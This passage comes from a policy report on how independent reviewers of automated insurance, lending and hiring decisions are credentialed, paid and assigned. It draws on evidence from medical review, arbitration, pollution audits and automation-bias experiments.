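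Matching a reviewer to a case takes more judgement than checking a licence. An orthopaedic surgeon would be an expert in Gene Lokken's fractured leg and ankle, but the dispute was about how much more rehabilitation he needed at 91, and a geriatrician or rehabilitation physician might well know more about that. URAC's rules partly deal with this by also requiring experience in the field that typically manages the "issue under review", but someone at the IRO still has to decide what the issue is. NAIRO lists reviewers from the wrong specialty among the concerns of insurers and patients, and mismatches have also been a problem in California.

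URAC requires IROs to verify licences and board certification with the body that issued them instead of accepting a copy from the doctor. This should catch forged and expired documents. It works less well for recent practice, because no board certifies that a doctor has seen patients recently. NAIRO mentions only that IROs must collect the dates and length of clinical experience, although it also says that they independently verify reviewers' qualifications in general.

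The last credential is the IRO's own accreditation. Iowa presumes that an accredited IRO meets its requirements if the state insurance commissioner has found the accreditor's standards at least as strict as the state's own, and the commissioner may rely on NAIC's assessment. Under the Illinois Administrative Code's *Operational Requirements*, IROs must hold URAC accreditation unless the state's insurance director finds that no acceptable accreditor exists. IPRO, an IRO that handles cases for 20 states, says on its page *Independent Review Organization (IRO)* that accreditation lasts three years.

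This arrangement saves each state from vetting thousands of doctors. The state relies on URAC, URAC relies on the IRO's procedures, and the IRO relies on the licensing and specialty boards. A poor match between a doctor and a case could easily go unnoticed in an inspection held every three years. The patient might spot it, because the IRO must state the reviewer's qualifications in its decision, but by then the decision is binding.

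None of these rules requires a reviewer to understand the insurer's software. In a position paper from May, NAIRO (2026) says its members will train reviewers to question AI output and recognise where a system is competent, and that a qualified human must make the final determination. The promise is welcome, but the paper sets no exam or minimum training hours. It also deals mainly with the tools reviewers use themselves, such as software that sorts a patient's records, and much less with how to assess a tool like nH Predict.

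### Candidates in finance and hiring

Lending has no profession whose members judge credit decisions the way doctors judge treatment. American mortgage loan originators need a licence or registration to take applications and negotiate terms, but it does not qualify them to judge whether a lender's scoring system treated someone correctly.

Actuaries are probably the closest candidates. They estimate risks for insurers and pension funds and have long used statistics to sort people into risk groups. The American Academy of Actuaries maintains the US Qualification Standards for actuaries who issue formal opinions. The standards require a recognised professional qualification, at least three years of responsible actuarial experience, and knowledge of the relevant law and area of practice.

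They must also complete 30 hours of continuing education a year. Since a revision that took effect in 2022, the standards have required at least one of those hours to cover bias, including bias in data, algorithms and models. That is modest, but it exceeds the medical requirements.

Actuaries largely decide for themselves whether they are qualified for an assignment. If someone complains, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline can investigate and recommend discipline, and the actuary's professional association can suspend or expel them.

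However, a credential in insurance may not carry over to lending. Actuaries don't necessarily know credit law, and a review of one refused loan would not obviously count as the kind of formal opinion the standards cover. An actuary hired by a lender as a reviewer would have the right mathematical training, but it might be unclear which professional standards applied to the work. The profession would need to settle this before the credential offered a borrower much protection.

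In hiring, occupational psychologists, who study how to select people for jobs, are better candidates for the role of reviewer. In the UK, only people registered with the Health and Care Professions Council, the statutory regulator, can use that title, and the council can strike them off its register. The British Psychological Society also keeps a register of people qualified to use psychological tests. Personnel staff who are not psychologists can join if they show an assessor that they can choose, administer and interpret tests, with separate qualifications for ability and personality tests. This register is voluntary, but publishers often sell tests only to people with a suitable qualification, so someone who lost theirs might be unable to buy some tests.

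ISO 10667, an international standard for assessing people at work, applies to employers and the companies that supply assessments. It covers how they should agree on, run and evaluate an assessment, and it calls for providers to use competent staff. It doesn't credential those staff individually, so an assessment company's compliance would not qualify a particular employee to hear appeals.

In 2023, the US Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) published recommendations that apply much the same standards to AI-based hiring assessments as to older tests. Scores should be fair and consistent, relate to the job and predict performance, and developers should document their decisions well enough for others to check them. Reviewers can use these standards to decide what to ask about, for example, software that scores video interviews. But state boards, not SIOP, license psychologists,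 and many American occupational psychologists have no licence because their work does not require one.

Even a well-qualified psychologist could not answer SIOP's questions from one rejected application. They would also need the developer's validation study, which tests whether scores predict performance.

### Credentials for judging the software

In most places, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of some hiring software but does not require the auditors to hold a credential. Several organisations have started to offer credentials, and California has passed two laws on the subject.

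| Credential | Who can hold it | What it requires | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AI audit certificate | People with an existing audit credential | An exam | ISACA |
| ForHumanity's auditor certificate | People who complete its training | Exams on particular audit schemes | ForHumanity |
| URAC's AI accreditation | Health care organisations | Assessment against URAC's standards | URAC |
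| Registration under California's AB 1405 | Individual auditors and firms | A fee, disclosures and rules of conduct, but no exam | Government Operations Agency, from 2029 |
| Designation under California's SB 813 | Auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk | Criteria due by 2028 | The same agency |

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security specialists, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a credential such as ISACA's own for information systems auditors, so they should already know how to gather evidence and document findings. The exam covers AI governance, how organisations run AI systems, and how to audit them. Holders must follow ISACA's code of ethics.

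ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria for particular laws and trains people to apply them. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a voluntary network of practitioners that seeks to make algorithmic auditing a profession with common standards. It perhaps comes closest of these groups to a professional body in its aims, but it has no legal power over who can audit. An auditor who loses a private certificate or leaves the association can generally keep working.

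URAC's health care AI accreditation goes to organisations, so it cannot show that a particular reviewer is competent. NAIRO recommends it to IROs as one of several standards for governing their own use of AI. If an insurer were accredited, that would suggest the insurer had procedures for managing its software. This is useful background to an appeal but weak evidence that a given denial was right.

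In September 2025, the UK government set out a plan for a profession of AI assurance, which means checking and reporting on whether AI systems work as their developers claim. The government planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assessors need. These would be groundwork for possible certification or registration, but would not themselves create a credential that an assessor could lose. The plan concerns people who assess AI systems, whereas BCS's proposed register would cover the people who build and run them.

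### California's two laws

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, while SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for auditors with greater expertise.

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

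To register, auditors pay an annual fee and tell the agency which laws they audit against, which standards they apply and any certifications they hold. They must also explain the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate or reliable. The law requires no exam, degree or minimum experience, but auditors must make sure that each audit team collectively has the necessary skills. The agency may also adopt further professional standards. Registration is therefore poor evidence of competence at first, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

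The agency can investigate reports of misconduct. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Unregistered auditors cannot sell covered audits, so removal would be much like losing a licence, and a far stronger penalty than losing a private certificate.

Accountants with a current California licence can meet the law's rules on independence and competence by following their profession's own standards. Those standards require them to be competent for the work they accept, but accountants don't have to show any specific training in AI. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. The board licenses accountants and remains responsible for disciplining them, while the agency deals with everyone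 else.

The industry supported the idea of a register. The audit firm BABL AI reports that its founder testified on an earlier version of AB 1405 and also attended as a representative of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Established auditors have a reasonable interest in keeping out careless competitors, but they may also benefit from rules that make the market harder to enter. AB 1405 doesn't seem to create much of a barrier, since it requires no exam and limits fees to the cost of running the scheme.

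The enacted text of SB 813 defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest, and can identify suitable methods for assessing risk.

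The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Possible grounds include misrepresentation, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence or integrity. Designated organisations will have to report each year on their methods and any changes in their funding or governance.

Developers and users of AI do not have to hire an IVO, though earlier drafts of the law gave them more reason to. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have had courts presume, in certain lawsuits, that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system. Under the enacted law, a court can consider an audit that follows one of the identified standards, but the audit does not settle the case. Demand for IVOs will probably depend on whether customers, insurers or other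 regulators start asking for their assessments.

Neither law gives a patient, borrower or job applicant a way to appeal. Both cover system audits, and a clinician who reviewed one denied treatment would almost certainly not need to register. The laws could still help appeals indirectly, by giving reviewers a list of people to ask about the software and some way to check those people's backgrounds.

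### Combining subject and system expertise

Reviewers need expertise in the subject of a decision, in the software behind it, or in both, depending on the dispute. Clinical knowledge is usually enough to review a denied treatment. Lending is different because the likelihood that a person will repay is a statistical estimate. An experienced loan officer could correct a wrong debt figure, but would probably need some knowledge of statistics to tell whether the resulting score was sound.

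A software expert, by contrast, might confirm that a program worked as designed without noticing that its forecast made no sense for the patient.

One solution is to train each reviewer in both fields. This keeps the cost of each review down and makes it clear who decides. It suits actuaries and occupational psychologists best, because their training already includes statistics and the evaluation of tests or models. A short course could teach most doctors about common software errors and automation bias, but it would not equip them to examine a machine-learning system.

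The alternative is a mixed panel, with a subject expert and a system expert. Each can have deeper knowledge, but the panel costs more and needs a rule for disagreements. IROs already vary the type of expert to suit the dispute. NAIRO includes legal specialists in its description of who reviews cases, because some appeals depend on the wording of a health plan rather than medical judgement. An IRO could likewise call in a software specialist when a dispute depends on how a program handled the data.

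Canada's rules for automated decisions by the federal government show how hard it is to get both kinds of expertise from one reviewer. Departments score each system's likely impact from 1 to 4, and systems at level 2 or above need peer review before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should have relevant technical knowledge, such as statistics or machine learning, and ethical knowledge, such as privacy or public policy. They should also have at least five years of experience, though the department can accept a mix of education and experience.

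At levels 2 and 3, the rules require only one expert, who may have to cover everything from source code to fairness. Level 4 systems need at least two experts and two independent reports. The guide strongly recommends several experts at every level. It doesn't specifically require anyone with experience of the decisions being automated, such as someone who has assessed immigration applications, so even a panel with strong technical and ethical knowledge could lack subject expertise.

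Canadian reviewers do not need a licence or certificate from a professional body. They can come from government, universities, civil society groups or private companies, and the department chooses them and judges their qualifications. A reviewer who has no professional credential to lose may face little more than a damaged reputation and fewer future contracts for poor work. Some reviewers will belong to professions that discipline their members, but the rules do not require this.

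Canada's peer reviews are system audits, and a person who disputes a decision cannot request one. The reports could still help an appeal reviewer, because departments must publish the full report or a plain-language summary before launch and, under the guide, reviewers should record which version of the model they examined.

Insurers and lenders could copy this part fairly cheaply. Thousands of disputed decisions may come from the same version of a program, so a system expert could examine that version once and describe its known weaknesses for every appeal reviewer to read. A doctor would then know, without studying the code, that a forecast tended to go wrong for, say, very old patients with several injuries. The expert would have to update the description whenever the program changed substantially, and someone independent of the insurer would need to check it. For medicine, this seems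 a better use of scarce specialists than putting one on every case. In lending and hiring, reviewers will more often need to question the model itself, so a panel or a reviewer with training in both fields may be worth the cost.

### Whether credentials lead to better reviews

There doesn't appear to be any published study of whether a particular credential makes external reviewers more accurate. The rules make such a study difficult, because an independent review organization that requires five years of experience has no reviewers with less experience to compare them with. Overturn rates don't measure accuracy either, because a reviewer who reverses many denials could be correcting mistakes or approving unnecessary treatment.

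Credentials may be a poor guide to how well someone reviews, though the evidence here comes from journal peer review, not oversight of automated decisions. Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied 306 experienced peer reviewers at a medical journal, using editors' ratings of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better ratings. Younger reviewers and those at university-run hospitals did somewhat better, but all the factors were weak predictors.

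Reviewing a scientific paper differs from deciding whether a patient needs treatment, and everyone in the study already had considerable expertise, so the results do not suggest that people without medical training could review denials equally well. A credential can exclude people who lack basic knowledge but help little in identifying the best of those who qualify. It also means that a licensing board can discipline the reviewer, which is useful even if it doesn't improve the average review.

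An IRO could test specialty matching by sending the same closed cases to doctors from matching and non-matching specialties, without telling them the original result, and having a separate panel of specialists judge their answers. Giving half of the doctors in each group a short account of the insurer's software would also show whether technical information improved their decisions or only made them more willing to accept the software's output.

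## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

A reviewer can have the right licence, specialty and experience and still depend for income on the company whose decision is under review. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in this position. They knew how to measure pollution. Audit teams had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. But the factories hired and paid the auditors, so an auditor could lose a client by reporting honestly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit.

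### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose a reviewer concludes that an insurer's denial was wrong. Overturning it could cost the reviewer future work from that insurer. Upholding it could bring a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of accreditation, but only if somebody finds out. Upholding the wrong decision pays when:

repeat business lost by overturning > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an IRO makes $100,000 a year in profit from an insurer that chooses its own reviewers. If each reversal raises the chance that the insurer will go elsewhere by half a percentage point, overturning a denial costs the IRO $500 on average. If one wrong ruling in 100 is discovered and the penalty is $20,000, wrongly upholding a denial costs it $200 on average. The IRO is therefore $300 better off, on average, when it upholds a denial it knows to be wrong.

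| Design | Average loss from overturning | Average penalty for upholding | Does upholding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer chooses one IRO | $500 | $200 | Yes |
| Insurer rotates cases among three IROs it has hired | $167 | $200 | No, but only just |
| Insurer and patient strike names from a list, and only the insurer knows the reviewers' records | $500 | $200 | Yes |
| Levy on all insurers pays, but the insurer still chooses | $500 | $200 | Yes |
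| Regulator assigns cases | $0 | $200 | No |
| Regulator assigns cases, but the IRO also earns $60,000 a year from the insurer for other work | $300 | $200 | Yes |
| Insurer chooses, but independent re-checks catch one wrong ruling in ten | $500 | $2,000 | No |

Rotation reduces the loss because each IRO gets only a third of the insurer's work. But an insurer with three IROs under contract can also more easily drop one of them. If that doubled the risk from each reversal, the loss would be about $333, and upholding would again be more profitable for the IRO.

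A levy changes where the money comes from, but an independent review organization that wants more of it still has to please whoever assigns the cases. Levies work better when an independent body also assigns the cases, as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service does by giving them to its own staff.

The model leaves out conscience. Most doctors presumably dislike upholding a denial they believe is wrong, which makes them less willing to do it. But the pressure can also influence them unconsciously. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The model also treats the IRO and its doctors as one reviewer. In practice the IRO is the one that loses the contract, but it could pass the pressure on by giving more cases to doctors whose rulings keep clients happy.

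### Self-insured plans and California

Self-insured employer plans use something close to the rotation design. They must contract with three IROs, according to NAIRO, and under federal guidance they should rotate cases among them or use another unbiased method, such as random selection. A plan therefore can't send a difficult case to whichever IRO seems most likely to rule in its favor, but it can choose the three and decide whether to renew their contracts.

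URAC prohibits the more obvious conflicts of interest. Reviewers' pay cannot depend on how they rule, they must have no professional, family or financial ties to the parties, and they sign a statement confirming this for each case. These rules cover the individual doctor but do less about the IRO's incentive to keep a client. Many insurers also hire IROs to conduct their internal appeals. An IRO must disclose the names of those clients if the state requires it, and the state can then send an external review to a different IRO. NAIRO discusses this as a "perceived" conflict of interest, which seems too generous when the same plan buys both kinds of review.

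California moved the hiring of outside reviewers from health plans to state regulators. *Ten Years of California's Independent Medical Review Process* (Kelch and Kuhns, 2012) describes a 1996 law that required plans to arrange outside reviews when they refused experimental treatment to patients with terminal conditions. A 1999 law extended review to any denial based on medical necessity and made the state's two insurance regulators responsible for contracting with an independent review organization (IRO) from January 1, 2001. The IRO must be independent of every health plan doing business in the state, and no plan employee or board member can sit on its board.

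An IRO in California therefore has little to lose by overturning a plan's decision. It still has to please its client, the regulator, which might prefer cheap and quick reviews but has no obvious reason to want denials upheld. By 2012 both regulators were using the same company, MAXIMUS, so they had no other IRO's rulings to compare with its own.

We can't tell from California's record how much the change of client affected rulings, because the state widened the range of cases at the same time. A comparison with self-insured plans would also be difficult, since their members and benefits differ.

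### Letting both sides strike names

In American securities arbitration, both sides help choose the arbitrator. Customers with a complaint against their broker must generally take it to arbitrators supplied by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA generates a random list of names, each side strikes some and ranks the rest, and the remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. This seems fair because each side can remove the people it most distrusts.

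*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examined about 4,700 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. It compared arbitrators' awards after controlling for the type of claim, the place and year, and the financial adviser's record. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

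For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues also had the original lists of names, which FINRA had drawn at random. They compared arbitrators on the same list and found that those with below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those with above-average awards. Because of the random draw and the same-list comparison, differences between cases cannot easily explain the gap.

The likely explanation is that brokerage firms know the arbitrators better. Firms go through arbitration repeatedly and reportedly keep lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers go through it once. Customers with lawyers who specialised in these disputes got arbitrators whose awards were typically about 8 percentage points higher than those of arbitrators who heard unrepresented customers.

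Arbitrators earn money only when they are chosen for a case, and the two sides' rankings in effect decide who is chosen. If firms strike the arbitrators who are most generous to customers, each arbitrator has a reason to be slightly less generous than the others, and the whole pool shifts towards the industry. Using a mathematical model, Egan and colleagues estimate that arbitrators assigned without input from either side would award 61% of the amount claimed on average, instead of 53%, a difference of about $60,000 per case. Roughly 60% of the difference comes from firms' better use of their strikes and 40% from the shift in the pool. A good lawyer can help a customer use strikes better but cannot undo the shift in the pool.

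The $60,000 is less certain than the finding about who gets chosen. It depends on how far arbitrators will depart from what they think is fair to get work. Egan and colleagues inferred this from a rise in awards of about 5 percentage points after a 2007 rule limited each side to four strikes per list. Their calibration implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by 1% of the claim for an extra $100 of income. They also measure awards against what arbitrators would consider fair without the pressure to get work, which may differ from what customers deserved.

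Under this model, some reforms that seem helpful would hurt customers. Doubling arbitrators' fees would lower the average award by about 6 percentage points, because arbitrators would have more to lose from being struck. Allowing six strikes instead of four from a list of ten would lower the average award by about the same amount. A longer list with the same number of strikes would help customers, since firms could remove a smaller share of the generous arbitrators.

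A patient, borrower or job applicant would be in much the same position as these customers. They would probably have one dispute, while the insurer, lender or employer could learn from hundreds. Strike lists work better in disputes between unions and employers, where both sides use arbitrators often enough to know them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing reviewers' incentives comes from a two-year experiment on auditors in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 factories, mostly textile plants. They randomly chose about half to be audited under new rules, while the rest hired auditors as before.

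Under the old rules, the audits were often too cheap to be genuine. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for a year's audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors who had agreed on the result in advance could save money by skipping some of the measurements. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but it considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

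The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured the pollution for a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

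Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged re-checks at some factories under the old rules. The results show how auditors had misreported particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke. Auditors had placed 73% of these factories just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Several firms worked under both sets of rules, and their reports differed depending on which rules applied, so it is unlikely that the improvement came simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

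About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most reason to respond, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

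The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because re-checks do little if factories still hire lenient auditors, and auditors assigned at random still need a fee high enough to pay for honest work. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

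Higher pay had opposite effects in Gujarat and in the arbitration model. In Gujarat it came with random assignment and re-checks, so auditors had to be accurate to keep earning it, whereas securities arbitrators in the model would have to please the firms. Paying medical reviewers more could therefore help or harm patients, depending on who chooses them.

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to adopt in medical review. A state could collect review fees from insurers and assign each case at random to one of several accredited independent review organizations (IROs). Re-checking their decisions is harder because no instrument measures medical necessity. If a second doctor disagrees with the first, either could be right, and a bonus for agreement might encourage reviewers to give the conventional answer. Random assignment partly solves this problem by giving IROs similar mixes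 of cases. If one IRO upholds far more denials than the rest, the regulator has a good reason to examine its rulings.

The reduction in pollution is the result least likely to carry over automatically. Factories responded because honest reports could lead to expensive penalties. An insurer that only has to pay for the treatment it should have covered has much less reason to improve its original decisions.

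### Pay that depends on the outcome

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays the companies that review requests a share of the spending they prevent, called "averted expenditures", instead of a fixed fee or a fee per claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts the share at up to 25%. The newsletter, which opposes the pilot, also reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had an incentive to deny as many claims as possible. These companies do not hear appeals, but paying appeal reviewers the same way would create similar problems.

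The clinicians who sign recommendations against payment work for companies that earn more when Medicare spends less. According to *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a guide to the agency's payment schemes, paying companies this way departs from prior authorization laws that generally restrict pay based on coverage decisions.

CMS has tried to offset the incentive. The companies bear the full cost of reviewing requests, however many times they are resubmitted. CMS says it will not pay them for denials that patients or providers overturn on appeal, and that they may have to return money for those denials. It also adjusts their share based on performance. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

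Returning the money may not deter the company much. Suppose a wrong denial saves Medicare $1,000 and the company's share is $200. If patients overturn one wrong denial in ten, the company keeps its $200 the other nine times, for an average gain of $180 per wrong denial before costs. To break even, it would have to lose $2,000 for each overturned denial, ten times its share. The cost of handling resubmissions would reduce the gain, as would a good chance of losing the contract.

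Early results are hard to interpret. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, found that use of the targeted services fell about 20% in the six pilot states, relative to other states. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. Some of it probably was, since Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF figures showing that average Medicare spending per service for skin substitutes, one of the main targets, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. But National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports an initial approval rate of only 62% in Texas, which could reflect wasteful requests, missing paperwork or excessive denials.

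CMS monitors the companies. In the first three months, it asked at least four of the six for information or a plan to fix problems, according to records that TechTarget describes. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix Health, which handles Washington state, to correct its slow reviews. These interventions mostly concerned delays, technical failures and poor communication. Because lateness is much easier to detect than a wrong denial, we can learn little from them about the chance of detecting a wrong denial, which is what matters in the model.

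The payment method has also become a political problem. In May, a congressional watchdog decided that Congress could vote to overturn the pilot, and Democrats introduced resolutions to do so, according to *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to block the pilot's funding. Neither the resolutions nor the committee vote stopped the pilot by itself.

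### Pay for each case

Reviewers paid a flat fee per case earn the same however they rule, but they can still gain from having more cases. The US arbitration system for surprise medical bills is an example. Since 2022, patients treated in an emergency by a provider outside their insurance network have generally owed no more than they would have owed an in-network provider. If the insurer and provider can't agree on the rest of the bill within 30 days, either can go to arbitration. Each submits a figure, and the arbitrator must pick one.

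The two sides can choose a certified arbitrator together, and the government chooses one if they can't agree. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee, which is the same whoever wins. But under the scheme's original rules, arbitrators earned nothing for checking a case they then rejected as ineligible, which gave them a reason to accept doubtful cases.

The government expected about 17,000 disputes in the first year. Parties filed nearly 1.5 million in 2024, and providers won about 85% of those that arbitrators decided. Providers choose which bills to dispute and may choose well, so their win rate doesn't prove bias. But they also file most of the disputes, so arbitrators as a group would lose work if providers stopped finding the process worthwhile.

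### Europe's dispute bodies for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and lets the person who complains choose the reviewer. Users can challenge a platform's decisions, many of them automated, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 21, they choose from outside dispute bodies that national regulators certify for up to five years. These bodies must have relevant expertise and be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and they cannot tie their reviewers' pay to the outcome. The reviewers do not have to belong to a profession.

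Platforms provide most of the money through case fees. Users pay nothing or a nominal amount. A platform that loses must cover the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, while one that wins usually can't recover its costs from the user. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body, started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It initially charged the platform €95 per case and the user €5, which it refunded if the user won.

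Platforms pay most of a review body's bills, but a body that often sided with them could lose users to a competitor. Platforms can reasonably object that this gives the bodies a reason to attract weak complaints and decide them in users' favour. However, the law caps the fees that bodies charge platforms at the cost of the service, and a regulator can withdraw certification from a body that is no longer independent. The rulings are also not binding, so platforms can refuse to follow them.

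The European Commission reports that the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That rate is weak evidence of bias in either direction, since users with good cases are probably more likely to complain. Appeals Centre Europe can also rule for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed content, so its reversal rate partly measures whether platforms cooperate.

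Regulators could remove much of the review bodies' incentive to please users by assigning cases at random among bodies with the right language and expertise. Platforms could continue to pay the bodies. Users would lose their choice of reviewer, but probably few of them know enough about the bodies to choose well.

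## How a reviewer examines an automated decision

Random assignment can remove a reviewer's reason to please one side, but the reviewer still has to reach a sound decision from a file that the deploying organisation mostly put together. The outcome depends on what the file contains, what question the rules tell the reviewer to answer, and whether the reviewer reads the file with any care, which even a qualified doctor may not do.

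### One case file

Suppose a 62-year-old woman breaks her hip. Her insurer's software predicts she will need 17 days in a rehabilitation facility, and the insurer stops paying after day 17. Her doctor thinks she needs three more weeks. She loses her internal appeal and asks for external review in a state that follows the insurance regulators' model act.

The insurer has five business days to send the independent review organisation (IRO) the documents it considered when it denied the patient's claim. The patient can add evidence, such as a physiotherapist's notes. The IRO forwards this evidence to the insurer, which can still reverse the denial. If the insurer misses the deadline, the IRO can rule in the patient's favour for that reason alone.

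The reviewer then considers the patient's medical records, her doctor's recommendation, reports from other clinicians, the terms of her plan, the insurer's clinical criteria and any relevant practice guidelines. The file should also include the software's forecast if the insurer considered it. But an insurer that says its medical director decided without relying on the forecast could leave it out, and the reviewer would have no obvious way of knowing.

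The model act gives the reviewer no specific right to see a program's error rates or its results for similar patients. The reviewer might therefore see the 17-day forecast without knowing whether such forecasts are usually right for people with broken hips. This matters less in medicine, where the reviewer can mostly settle the dispute from the patient's own records, than it would for a refused loan, where the score may be most of the lender's case.

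The IRO must give its decision in writing, with the main reasons and the evidence behind them, but it doesn't have to explain where the forecast went wrong. Adding a sentence to explain this would take little effort and could help a system auditor find the patients for whom the software tends to fail.

### Deciding afresh or checking the rules

The standard of review determines how far a reviewer may replace the original judgement with their own. Under the model act, the insurer's earlier conclusions do not bind the IRO, so the reviewer decides the medical question afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review. The reviewer still can't award a treatment that the plan excludes.

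American courts often defer more to the insurer. If an employer's health plan gives the insurer discretion to interpret the plan's terms, a court generally asks only whether the insurer abused that discretion, so it can uphold a denial it would not have made itself. In a still narrower review, the reviewer checks only whether the organisation followed its own rules, for example whether the program had the patient's correct age and injury and whether staff applied its forecast as company policy required.

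The woman with the broken hip could win or lose on the same evidence, depending on the standard of review. A reviewer deciding afresh would overturn the denial if they agreed with her doctor. A court looking for an abuse of discretion might prefer the doctor's view but still uphold the denial, because an insurer could reasonably rely on a forecast drawn from millions of patients. A reviewer checking only whether the rules were followed would uphold the denial as long as the data were right. Software probably makes deferential review favour insurers more than it used to, because a forecast from a large database looks like a reasonable basis for a decision even when it is wrong about the patient.

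Reviewers find it harder to decide a case afresh in lending and hiring. No profession judges credit decisions, and a reviewer who approved a loan would be risking the bank's money. In hiring, the reviewer would also need the other applicants' files, since giving one person the job usually means refusing it to someone else. Checking whether the rules were followed is more practical in these sectors and can correct wrong data, but it doesn't examine whether the rules are sound.

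| Error | Deciding one case afresh | Checking the rules in one case | Comparing many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program used the wrong age | Usually corrects the result | Catches it if the reviewer checks the original records | Unlikely to catch it |
| The program misapplied its own rule | Usually corrects the result without finding the cause | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it if it recurs |
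| The rule suits most people but not this one | Likely to catch it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The forecasts are too short for everyone | Corrects one case at a time | Misses it | Likely to catch it, given data on outcomes |
| The system favours one group | Rarely catches it | Rarely catches it, unless the rule mentions the group | Likely to catch it |

As with iTutorGroup's rejected applicants, group bias rarely shows in a single file. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment, led from the University of Washington, in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to another racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to leave out one good candidate. An appeal reviewer reading that person's file would see only that someone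 qualified had lost to other qualified people. The researchers could see the bias when they compared 1,526 of these decisions.

### Experiments with faulty advice

Automation bias can lead people to stop looking for evidence once the software has given an answer, or to give too little weight to contrary evidence they see.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment had 528 participants from an online panel and covered 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to read each set of five résumés, in which names and memberships of student and ethnic organisations signalled race. They made one set of choices without advice, then three more with recommendations from a simulated AI. When the AI was severely biased, it recommended every qualified candidate from one group and nobody from the other. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

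| AI advice | Estimated chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 25% |
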